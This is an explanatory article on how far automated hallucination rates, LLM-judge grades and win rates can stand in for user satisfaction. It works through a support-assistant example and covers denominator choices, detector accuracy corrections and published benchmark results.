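# Can automated hallucination, quality and win-rate scores stand in for user satisfaction?

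## The scores, the users and the decision to be made

An AI assistant is a program that answers people's requests in ordinary language. Most assistants now run on a large language model, a system that generates text. The teams behind these products often change them by rewriting the model's instructions, swapping one model for another, or connecting the assistant to different documents. Before a change is released, someone has to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. The first evidence available is usually a set of automated scores, which the team can compute from the assistant's output without asking any users.

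Suppose a company runs version A of its support assistant and is deciding whether to replace it with version B. The team tests both versions on the same 1,000 customer requests. A detector flags 12% of A's answers and 8% of B's for hallucination, which means containing something false or unsupported. A language model grades the answers out of 5, giving A an average of 4.1 and B an average of 4.3. When shown both answers to the same request, it prefers B's 56% of the time. All three scores favour B, but the team wants to know whether customers will be more satisfied with B, and no customers rated the answers.

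### Three kinds of score

A *hallucination rate* is the share of claims, answers or questions on which a system states something false or unsupported. The rate means little unless the reader knows which of these it is a share of. A *detector* does the labelling, and is either a classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) or a judge. Here the rate is a share of answers, and the detector flagged 120 of A's thousand and 80 of B's.

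A *judge* is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. A *content-quality score* is the judge's grade for one answer or conversation, either overall or on criteria such as relevance and clarity. The 4.1 and the 4.3 are averages of these scores. A *pairwise win rate* is the share of head-to-head comparisons that one version's answers win. B's is 56%. In this example the grades and the win rate come from the same judge, so they are not independent evidence. If that judge favors long answers and B's answers are longer, both figures go up.

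An older family of scores, *reference-based metrics*, compares an answer with a stored correct answer or a source text. These metrics suit questions whose answer somebody can write down in advance, but only some support requests are like that.

### False is not the same as unsupported

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two faults that the word "hallucination" covers. A *factual error* is a false statement, while an *unfaithful statement* is one that the documents given to the system do not support, whether or not it is true.

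Suppose the company cut its return window from 30 days to 14 last week and nobody updated the help page. The assistant reads the page and tells a customer they have 30 days, which is faithful to the page but factually wrong. It tells another customer that banks often take a few days to show a refund. This is true, but it is unfaithful because no help page mentions banks.

A well-known case illustrates the first fault. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times story from 2026, reports that the podcast host Thomas Germain wrote a blog post naming himself the winner of a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship that does not exist. A day later, Google's AI summary ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the win, a false claim that its source supported. For the second fault, Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language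 Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that may well be right but is missing from the reference text.

The two faults can move in opposite directions when a product changes. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, compared Google's summaries on the same 158 questions before and after a change of model. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, while answers that were right but contained at least one claim the cited pages did not support rose from 37% to 56%. The fall amounts to only about eight answers, though a larger run of the same test showed a similar drop. The rise is about thirty answers, but it depends on Oumi's assumption that the text Google's model received was the passages the summary linked to, because Oumi could not see the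 actual text. Even so, a team that tracked only one of these rates would have reported a clear improvement or a clear decline, depending on which rate it tracked.

So B's drop from 12% to 8% is ambiguous until the team says what its detector compares answers with. If the detector checks them against the help pages, B may have scored better partly by leaving out the remark about banks, which customers may have liked. Ji and colleagues note that true additions from outside the source can make a text more informative.

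### One conversation, four readings

The word "satisfied" needs the same care. Suppose a customer finds two charges for one month's subscription and asks for one back. The assistant apologises at length, explains how duplicate charges arise and says that a refund is on its way. The customer is relieved and rates the conversation 5 out of 5. But the refund request never reached the billing system, and over the following week the customer opens the assistant four more times to ask where the money is. Three reviewers read the transcript of the first conversation. They find it polite but wordy, notice that it gives no reference number, and give it an average score of 3.

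| Measure | What it records | Reading here |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | How well the assistant met the request, according to the person who made it | 5 out of 5 |
| Task success | Whether the user in fact achieved the goal, on a check that depends on nobody's opinion | Failure |
| Engagement | Observed use, such as returning or continuing | Four return visits, an unusually active user |
| Onlookers' ratings | How well people outside the conversation think it went | 3 out of 5 |

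These readings are all reasonable answers to different questions. Separating such questions is a practice older than AI assistants, and the international standard on usability (ISO, 2018) treats effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction as separate outcomes of using a product.

Satisfaction is an opinion, and it can change over time. The refund customer would not give a 5 a week later. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf, therefore collects ratings from users simulated by a language model twice, once when the agent delivers its result and again after the user has checked it. Satisfaction also depends on things a detector does not measure. In *UXBench* (2026), the main reasons for users' negative feedback on AI assistants were wordiness, unfinished tasks and misread intent. Accuracy appeared more among the reasons for positive feedback.

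Engagement is the hardest of the four to interpret, because the same behaviour can count for or against a product. At Meta, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier to predict whether a user would come back within six hours, and treated a return as the good outcome. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, uses a support agent as the running example and counts a customer who makes contact again within seven days as a failure. Both choices are sensible, because people return to a general assistant when they like it but often return to a support desk because their problem is still there. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI puts less weight on time spent and clicks than on whether people leave having done what they came for, but it treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign of usefulness.

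Onlookers' ratings deserve the most suspicion, if only because they are so often called "human evaluation" and mistaken for the users' view. Describing how far the two differ requires a *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such relationship. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of language models as graders, follows the usual convention of calling a correlation of 0.80 or more very strong, 0.60 to 0.79 strong, 0.30 to 0.59 moderate, and 0.10 to 0.29 weak.

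Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, compared users' ratings of an AI assistant with annotators' ratings. The assistant guided Alexa users in the United States through recipes and home repairs, and more than 5,000 of its conversations were rated by the user who had taken part. Finishing the task went with a higher rating, but the correlation was only 0.24. The researchers drew 100 conversations, 20 at each rating from 1 to 5, and asked three annotators to rate the transcripts from the user's perspective. When every rating was reduced to good or bad, the annotators' ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but at only 0.24 with the users' ratings. The annotators matched the user's verdict 61% of the time. A rater who called every conversation good would have matched it 60% of the time, because 60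 of the 100 conversations were good by the study's cut-off.

Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter standards, citing average ratings of 2.7 from annotators and 3.4 from users. The 3.4 looks like the average for all the rated conversations. In a sample with equal numbers of conversations at each user rating, the users' average has to be 3.0, so the annotators were harsher, but by less than the paper suggests. Strictness alone would not explain the low correlation, since a uniformly strict rater would still rank the conversations in the same order. A more likely reason is that the transcript leaves out things the user knows. In *PersonaCUABench*, the simulated user, who knew the full need behind the request, gave ratings that separated successful from failed results better than those of an outside judge or human annotators.

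Third-party annotators also don't always agree with each other. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), their agreement on satisfaction was 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Averaging over several annotators made the ratings much steadier, but the result is still the annotators' judgment rather than the user's.

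### Why teams use a stand-in

Asking users is a direct way to learn their opinions, but few people answer. Ferreira and colleagues' assistant requested a rating at the end of every conversation and got one about 17% of the time, mostly 1s and 5s. Users also can't rate a new version until it is running.

The stronger method is a *live experiment*, or A/B test, in which the team gives B to a random group of real users, leaves the rest on A, and compares the two groups. Because chance decides who gets which version, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the version. However, A/B tests need time and traffic. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, a post for Spotify's engineering blog, writes that automated scoring takes hours and A/B tests take days or weeks. In the programme at Meta, a reading takes seven days, and a typical experiment gives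 an answer on only a handful of the candidates that teams would like to compare.

Automated scores are available without a long wait and cost less than human annotation. A team can run them on every draft of a prompt without exposing customers to a bad one. They are also repeatable, because the team can test versions A and B, and next month's version C, on the same requests. Li and colleagues kept a fixed suite of 4,832 test cases for this purpose. The judge's grades will still vary slightly from run to run.

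### What makes a proxy good enough

A *proxy* is a measure that a team uses in place of one that is harder to obtain. Spotify Engineering's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* adds that the substitution works only as long as the score tracks the real outcome. How closely it has to track that outcome depends on the decision the team has to make.

If a faulty update connected the support assistant to another company's help pages, the detector might flag 60% of answers and the average grade might fall to 2. Any proxy with some connection to users would be enough to justify stopping that release, even if the exact relationship between grades and satisfaction were unknown. Choosing between A and B is harder because both work and their grades differ by only 0.2. A modest mismatch between the judge's grading criteria and what customers want is enough to outweigh or reverse that difference.

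Published results fit this pattern. Li and colleagues found that their offline predictions agreed best with live experiments when the two versions ran on models of different capability tiers, and less well when the tiers matched. The level of detail matters too. On text questions in *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, a judge's scores for whole systems correlated with human judgments at above 0.95 in most conditions, but for single answers the figure was around 0.6 to 0.8. Errors on individual answers tend to cancel in an average. A support manager could therefore trust such a judge to rank several quite different assistants and still be wrong to use it for picking out yesterday's worst conversations. (The human judgments there came from annotators too.)

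A judge's errors do not always cancel out when two versions are compared. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a student compares two prompts for a feedback tool, one of which asks for plain writing. The judge's scores agree closely with those of human graders, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the judge also gives longer answers higher scores, and plain writing is shorter, so the plain version looks disappointing. This bias does little harm when long and short answers are spread evenly over both versions, but a great deal when one version is systematically shorter.

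Collecting more data does not help with this. On 1,000 comparisons, B's 56% has a 95% *confidence interval* of roughly 53% to 59%. The procedure that produces this range would capture the true win rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. Since the whole range lies above 50%, luck in which requests the team drew is an unlikely explanation for B's lead. But the true win rate is the rate at which this judge would prefer B over all requests of the same kind. With 10,000 comparisons, the interval would shrink to about two points wide but would still describe the judge's preference, not the customers'. A quick first check for the team is to compare the length of the answers. If B's are noticeably longer than A's, both the 4.3 and the 56% need a second look before anyone treats them as evidence that customers are more satisfied.

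## Reading a hallucination rate

The detector's figures for the support assistant, 12% for A and 8% for B, need a separate check because "hallucination rate" can refer to several methods of calculation. These can give different numbers for the same answers and sometimes rank systems differently. Four of these methods appear below, roughly in the order they came into use.

### Counting shared words

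The oldest method is a reference-based metric, which counts the words an answer shares with a stored correct answer. ROUGE, a widely used metric of this kind, is roughly the share of the stored answer's words, or short runs of words, that also appear in the assistant's answer. To get a hallucination rate, a team picks a cut-off, say 50%, and counts every answer that scores below it as hallucinated.

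A single wrong word can make an answer false while hardly changing a score that counts matching words. Suppose the stored answer is "Refunds reach your bank within five working days." If the assistant writes "Refunds reach your bank within nine working days", seven of the eight words match, so this false answer scores 88% and passes. If it writes "You should have the money in about a week", which is true, no words match and the answer fails. Counting pairs of neighbouring words doesn't fix this, since the false answer still matches five of the seven pairs.

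### Checking claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole of it loses information. Min and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed splitting the answer into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A checker then compares each atomic fact with a chosen knowledge source and marks it as supported or unsupported. The score for one answer is

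supported facts in the answer ÷ all facts in the answer

and a model's FActScore is the average of these scores over the prompts it responds to. Subtracting it from 1 gives a hallucination rate whose basic unit is the claim. Min and colleagues found the full procedure slow and expensive, and so developed an automatic version.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists the assumptions behind it: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact is equally important, and information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap. A company's help pages can easily break the last assumption. If an old page gives a return window of 30 days and a newer one gives 14, a checker can mark either number as supported, depending on which page it reads.

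Counting by claims also changes how long and short answers compare. If a short answer has 1 false claim in 5 and a long one has 2 in 20, the long answer looks better because 10% of its claims are false, compared with 20% for the short one. But a customer who acts on everything in the long answer will act on two false statements instead of one. A detector that only checks whether an answer contains anything false would mark both as hallucinated. The average for the pair also depends on how it is calculated. FActScore's method averages the two shares and gets 15%, while pooling the claims gives 3 out of 25, or 12%.

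### Asking a judge several times

*Chainpoll* (2023) has a judge read the whole answer without splitting it, reason step by step, and decide whether it contains a hallucination. The program repeats the request several times and calculates the share of verdicts that went each way. Repeating helps because a language model may give different verdicts on the same answer. A 3–2 split shows that the case is doubtful, which a single verdict would not reveal.

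Galileo, which develops evaluation tools, used ChainPoll for its Hallucination Index, an early ranking of 11 models. The index scores factual errors under *Correctness* and unfaithful statements under *Context Adherence*. Having both scores is useful, but both can miss the same error. For example, the support assistant took the 30-day return window from an outdated help page, so its answer adheres to its context. A correctness judge would mark the answer wrong only if it had information about last week's policy change, which its training data could not have covered.

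Galileo's published score averages the mean ChainPoll scores of the datasets for a task, so it is not the share of answers that contain hallucinations. Suppose a judge checks five answers five times each. If it finds a hallucination in one answer all five times and never in the others, the average is 0.8. The average is also 0.8 if it finds a hallucination in each answer once. By majority vote, the hallucination rate would be 20% in the first case and zero in the second. Galileo points out that the index is a language model's score, not a human evaluation. The next section covers how well such verdicts match human labels.

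### Letting the model say "I don't know"

The methods so far start from a model's answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) starts from questions with known answers. The researchers, who work at the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, used an automated agent to write 6,000 questions from authoritative publications in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test is *closed-book*, meaning that the model has no documents or web search to consult. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

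A second language model sorts the responses into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the stored answer is 24.8. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a response that admits to not knowing counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis then computes

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

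The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all.

The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in their first results.

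### How the denominator can decide the ranking

Suppose we ask two systems 100 questions each. System Y gets 45 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 50. System Z gets 95 right and 5 wrong.

| Errors as a share of | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 5 of 100, or 5% | 5 of 100, or 5% |
| Answers given | 5 of 50, or 10% | 5 of 100, or 5% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 5 of 55, or 9% | 5 of 5, or 100% |

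Systems Y and Z tie, Z wins, or Y wins by a huge margin, depending on the denominator, and all three results are calculated correctly. Dividing false answers by all questions gives a customer's chance of receiving a false answer. If the customer already has an answer and wants to know whether to trust it, the relevant rate is the share of given answers that are false. Artificial Analysis divides false answers by the number of questions the system did not answer correctly, which measures how often a system gives a false answer when it lacks the correct one.

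That last figure can matter a great deal when a system has a fallback. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates may suit products that pass difficult questions to other tools. A support assistant that can search the help pages or call a human agent is one example. But for a customer who only reads the answer, Z's 100% is a misleading description of a system that is right 95 times out of 100.

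FActScore is like a rate calculated over the answers given, because its average leaves out prompts that the model does not answer. Galileo's index averages over every sample, and its published method has no rule for refusals. If the judge passes a refusal because it contains nothing false, the index behaves like a rate calculated over all questions, and Y and Z get the same score.

The same reversal occurs among current models. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public and correcting faulty ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 questions in the new version. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the revised test, shows the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at a medium reasoning setting and its Gemini 4 Argon at a high one.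 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67.

Fable's accuracy minus its net score is the share of questions it gets wrong, about 12 in 100. It fails to answer 21 in 100 correctly, and 12 of those 21 are wrong answers, so its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis's definition is about 57%. The other rows below come from similar arithmetic on the October figures in Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The numbers are approximate because the published figures are rounded, and the share of answers given excludes partly correct answers.

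| Model and reasoning setting | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | 12 | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 17 | 21% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 7% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 4% | 4% |

Opus 5.5 has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2, yet it gives more wrong answers and fewer right ones. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower rate than Grok 4 (26% against 64%), but it got only 16% of the questions right, against Grok's 39%. Of the answers each model gave, about 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with about 50% of Grok's (again leaving aside partly correct answers).

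A system can also reach a very low rate without knowing much. On an earlier 2026 version of its results page, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, at 1%. The model's name indicates about a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. A 1% rate means that it declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it did not get right. Declining is honest, but nobody would choose a support assistant on its hallucination rate alone. In its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate.

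News coverage often omits what a hallucination rate is a percentage of. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported in November that Google's model hallucinates 4.2% "of the time". The number matches the medium setting on Artificial Analysis's page, but it is a percentage of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Voss also notes that the comparison covered models with at least 45% accuracy. Carbon therefore missed at most 55% of the questions, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 2 in every 100. At the high setting, the same model's rate was 11%. The article also compares the 4.2% with rates of 3% to 7% from a test in which models summarise a text they are given, although that is a different task and its rates have a different denominator.

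### What could be behind B's 8%

B's hallucination rate, measured over all 1,000 answers, may have dropped to 8% because B made fewer mistakes. Two other changes could produce the same drop without making B more accurate.

B's rate might be lower because its answers contain fewer claims. Suppose that 2.1% of each version's claims are false, that the errors are independent, and that A makes six claims per answer while B makes four. The chance that an answer contains at least one false claim is then 1 − 0.979⁶, or 12%, for A and 1 − 0.979⁴, or 8%, for B. If B's answers are longer than A's, the fall in the rate is more impressive.

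B might also decline more often. Suppose A attempts all 1,000 requests and gets 12% of them wrong, while B tells a third of customers to contact an agent and gets 12% of the rest wrong. B would make about 80 errors, which matches the 8% on the team's report. Both would have the same error rate on the requests they attempted, but about 333 of B's customers would get no answer from the assistant.

The team can check for both by publishing, alongside the rate, the number of claims per answer, requests declined and errors among the answers given. If B still makes fewer errors per claim and per attempted answer, the improvement in accuracy is probably real, as long as the detector's labels are sound.

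### What the rate leaves out

Even a perfectly measured improvement in the hallucination rate may matter little to customers, because the rate gives every error the same weight. Suppose 10 of A's 120 flawed answers misstate a price or a deadline, and 25 of B's 80 do. The hallucination rate has fallen by a third, but the number of these serious errors has more than doubled. One remedy is to decide in advance which errors count as serious. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, where work containing a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A support team could apply the same rule to answers that misstate amounts, deadlines or eligibility.

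Which model is preferable also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compared with Carbon at its high setting, Fable 5.2 gets about 21 more questions right per 100 and about 7 more wrong. Fable is the better choice if one wrong answer does less harm than three right answers do good. That may be true when customers ask how to change a display setting, but it is much less likely when they ask whether they can still cancel a contract.

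Omissions are harder to catch because there is no sentence to check. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore measures precision and not recall, so a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts. If an assistant tells a customer that returns are free for 14 days but leaves out that sale items are excluded, the help page may support every word, yet a customer with a sale item would be misinformed. Relevance raises a similar problem. Accurate instructions for resetting a password contain no hallucination, but they are useless to someone who asked how to close an account.

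Counting refusals isn't enough, because only some of them help the customer. If the return policy is on the help page, answering "I don't know" to a question about it is a failure. If a customer asks whether disputing a charge will affect their credit rating, passing the question to a person may be the best available response. A detector would label both refusals free of hallucination. Separating refusals by whether the documents contained the answer would show the team how many were unnecessary.

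A hallucination rate also depends on the choice of questions. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they used the results of leading models to keep the set difficult. They caution against assuming that their groupings of models carry over to questions of a different difficulty. Most support requests are easier, arrive with documents attached, and change more quickly. In the original question set, fewer than 2% of questions depended on information that first became public in 2025. Galileo's index for questions with documents draws on stories, Wikipedia articles and reading-comprehension exercises, and Galileo advises teams to test further with real data from their own task. A general ranking can help a team draw up a shortlist of models, but the team can't use it to estimate how often an assistant will misstate their company's return policy.

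### Answers that change between days

Most published rates come from asking each question once. This matters little for a total over thousands of questions, and when Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times, the net scores barely changed. Individual answers can still change from run to run while the total stays the same.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests whether chatbots' answers change over time. Its project page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, describes asking leading models the same questions every day and assessing the answers for factuality, timeliness and consistency. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks of answers in 2026, with staff annotating repeated responses to 22 questions by hand. On many questions the chatbots were accurate throughout. In a handful of cases they clearly failed to give consistent answers,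 and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. They also presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but the results show that a chatbot that answers a question correctly on the day of a test may answer it incorrectly the next day.

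It matters to customers whether an assistant gets the same questions wrong each time. Suppose one assistant always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, while another has a 10% chance of getting any question wrong each time it is asked. Both have a hallucination rate of 10% in a single run. If a customer asks the same question twice, the first assistant's answers will be either both right or both wrong, but the second assistant will give one right answer and one wrong answer 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The team could correct a stable error by rewriting a help page, but an unstable error may not recur when an engineer tries to reproduce a complaint. Running the 1,000 requests several times over a week or two would show which kind of error B makes.

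Repeated testing also requires new questions. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given misinformation about fake images and false claims then circulating online, both before and after the charity published articles about them. Publishing a correction online was not enough to fix the answers. A support team faces a smaller version of this problem whenever it updates a policy, so the days after an update are a good time to test.

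### Errors that customers cannot see

Despite these gaps, a hallucination rate can include errors that users' ratings tend to miss. A customer who is wrongly told that the return window is 30 days has no reason to doubt it and may rate the conversation 5 out of 5. The customer could notice the mistake when the company refuses the return three weeks later, but may not connect the refusal to the conversation.

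Expertise does not always protect people from this. Voss describes a public tracker that had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court penalised lawyers more than $110,000 for briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained eight fabricated quotations. The tracker contains only the errors that somebody caught, so it can't show how often they happen. But it shows that professionals with a strong incentive to check sometimes accept fluent falsehoods. They would probably have rated the text favourably when they received it.

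When a team measures errors on real traffic, the easiest conversations to review are the ones customers flag, but customers can flag only what they notice. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations in a month, customers flag 200, and reviewers find a false statement in 60 of those 200. The 30% error rate applies only to the flagged conversations. For the whole month, the team knows only that at least 60 conversations contained an error.

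To estimate the full number, the team has to draw conversations at random and check their claims against current company records, not just against the pages the assistant read. If reviewers checked 400 conversations and found errors in 32, the estimate would be 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 11%. At that rate, about 800 of the month's conversations would contain an error, and customers would have flagged only 60 of them.

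## Checking the detector against human labels

The reviewers in the last example checked the conversations themselves, but the 12% and 8% on the team's report come from a detector. The detector can miss a hallucination or flag an answer that doesn't contain one. The team can measure how often each mistake happens by having people label a sample of the same answers.

*Sensitivity* is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean answers that it passes. Both measures assume that the human labels are correct. Many papers on judges count a good answer as the "positive" case, which swaps the two terms.

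### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Call the true hallucination rate *t*. The detector flags some of the hallucinated answers correctly and some of the clean ones by mistake, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

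Suppose human labels show that the support team's detector has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. A's true rate is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.07 ÷ 0.65, or 10.8%. B's is 0.03 ÷ 0.65, or 4.6%. Both are lower than the flagged rates because clean answers are so common that false alarms outnumber misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge's raw rate overstates a low true rate and understates a high one. For this detector, the change from overstating to understating comes at a true rate of about 14%.

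The correction also widens B's lead, from 4 points to about 6. Schultzberg shows that if the detector is equally accurate on both versions, the raw difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.65 here. The detector therefore understates the gap but gets its direction right. If the multiplier were 0, the detector would flag the same share of answers whatever the true rate was, and no correction could recover the true rate.

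### If the detector is worse at catching B's mistakes

These calculations assume that the same pair of accuracy figures applies to both versions. Suppose B's errors are more fluent, for example because B words invented policies in the style of the help pages. If the detector catches only 30% of them, B's true rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.25, or 12%, which is higher than A's 10.8%.

| Per 1,000 answers | Hallucinated | Hallucinated and flagged | Clean but flagged | All flagged |
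|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sensitivity 0.70 | 108 | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| B, sensitivity 0.70 | 46 | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| B, sensitivity 0.30 | 120 | 36 | 44 | 80 |

The team would see 80 flagged answers from B in either case.

A fall in sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.30 is large, and B would stay ahead of A as long as sensitivity on B was above about 0.33. A much smaller change in specificity can erase B's lead. If B keeps close to the wording of the help pages, the detector may raise fewer false alarms on its clean answers. If the false-alarm rate dropped from 5% on A to 0.5% on B while sensitivity stayed at 0.70, B's true rate would be 10.8%, the same as A's. In Schultzberg's example, the mismatch is even smaller. A judge wrongly rejects three more of every hundred good answers from the new version, which makes a real improvement of 2 points look like a decline of 0.25 points.

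More test questions do not help, just as they do not help with a judge's bias towards long answers. A flagged rate of 8%, however precisely measured, would still fit a true rate of either 4.6% or 12%. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that asking the judge several times does not always help either. Suppose each request to the judge has a 70% chance of catching an error by A and a 30% chance of catching one by B. A majority vote over five requests would catch about 84% of A's errors and only 16% of B's, which widens the gap between the two detection rates. The team needs human labels on answers from both versions, because labels on A's answers alone give the detector's accuracy only on A.

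### What tests of detectors have found

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six kinds of hallucination metric, from word overlap to GPT-4 prompted as a judge. They used two collections of conversations based on documents, a set of factual questions, and a benchmark that mixes both tasks. Their 37 language models ranged from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. On five sets of answers with human labels, they scored agreement on scales where 1 is perfect and guessing earns about 0.5. GPT-4 had the best average, 0.74. A classifier trained on dialogue reached 0.83 on one set but 0.49 on another, and a scorer of factual consistency averaged 0.50. (The scales for the judge and the classifier differ from those for the other metrics, so the averages are only roughly comparable.)

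The metrics also correlated weakly with one another, and agreement between them could be misleading. On two of the sets, two metrics largely gave the same correct labels, but only because both flagged every answer as hallucinated and most of the answers were. Their specificity was zero, which overall accuracy alone would not show.

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on the source of the labels it is tested against. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested detectors that predict hallucination from signs of uncertainty inside a model, such as the low probability it assigned to its own words. Earlier studies had often labelled an answer hallucinated if its ROUGE overlap with the stored answer was low. The researchers replaced those labels with judgments from GPT-4o mini and recomputed each detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random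 correct one. In the worst case, AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, where 0.5 is guessing. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the loss by the lower figure; dividing by the starting figure gives 31%. Some detectors lost little, and a few improved.

Three people marked 200 of the answers to find out which labels were better. The judge agreed with them much more closely than ROUGE did, scoring 0.72 against 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. About six in ten of ROUGE's flags were false alarms. The researchers chose the 200 answers to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so neither agreement score describes typical answers.

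The same paper found that simple measures of answer length often did as well as the sophisticated detectors. Length may be a useful warning sign, since a model may produce longer answers when it lacks the relevant information. But a detector that mostly responds to length will give misleading comparisons when one version writes shorter answers than the other, as will a judge that favours long answers.

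*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which used four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, reports the weakest result. Cherif combined factual errors, coherence and fabrication into one score and compared it with answer quality, measured by matches with stored answers rather than human ratings. The correlation was 0.103, so the score accounts for about 1% of the variation in quality. Three of the six detectors in the study gave correct answers slightly higher hallucination scores than wrong ones, so Cherif reversed their scores. A team with no labels would not have known which scores to reverse, and without the reversal the correlation was −0.208.

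The judge was one of those three, and even after the reversal it barely beat guessing, with an AUROC of 0.51. All the language models in the study ran on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card, so the judge must have been small. The result is a reason to be wary of small detectors, but it is poor evidence about the judges a company could use today.

### How much stronger judges help

These judges may have done worse because they were old or small. The 2026 results support the view that a strong current model with access to the sources does much better. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared model and human judgments of whether claims were supported. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90% of claims and with another on 95%. It missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that the second annotator found, and GPT-5.2 missed one.

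In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded four leading models' answers about little-known subjects. It agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of the answers and ranked the models in the same order. It scored all four models slightly higher than the annotators did, and its own answers were inflated most, by 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.8. A bias of about one point between versions would not erase B's 4-point lead, but it could change the result of a closer comparison.

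Accuracy at this level makes it harder for detector errors to reverse the ranking of two versions. If the support team's detector had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, the flagged rates of 12% and 8% would correspond to true rates of 10.8% for A and 6.5% for B. Sensitivity on B would have to fall below 0.58 for B to be the worse version, and a difference in specificity alone could not reverse the order.

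A detector can agree with human labels overall but do poorly on the cases that matter. With a true rate of 10.8%, a detector that flagged nothing would agree with human labels on 89% of A's answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 classified 96% of answers correctly but only 57% of the ambiguous ones, which accounted for 60 of its 68 errors. The 96% figure is therefore unreliable if B gives more borderline answers than A.

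The way researchers choose a sample can also hide misses. The search audit sampled equal numbers of claims that Gemini had flagged and passed. Finding no misses among roughly 50 passed claims doesn't rule out misses in up to about 6% of all passed claims. In B's case, the detector passed 920 answers, and 6% of those would be about 55 undetected hallucinations.
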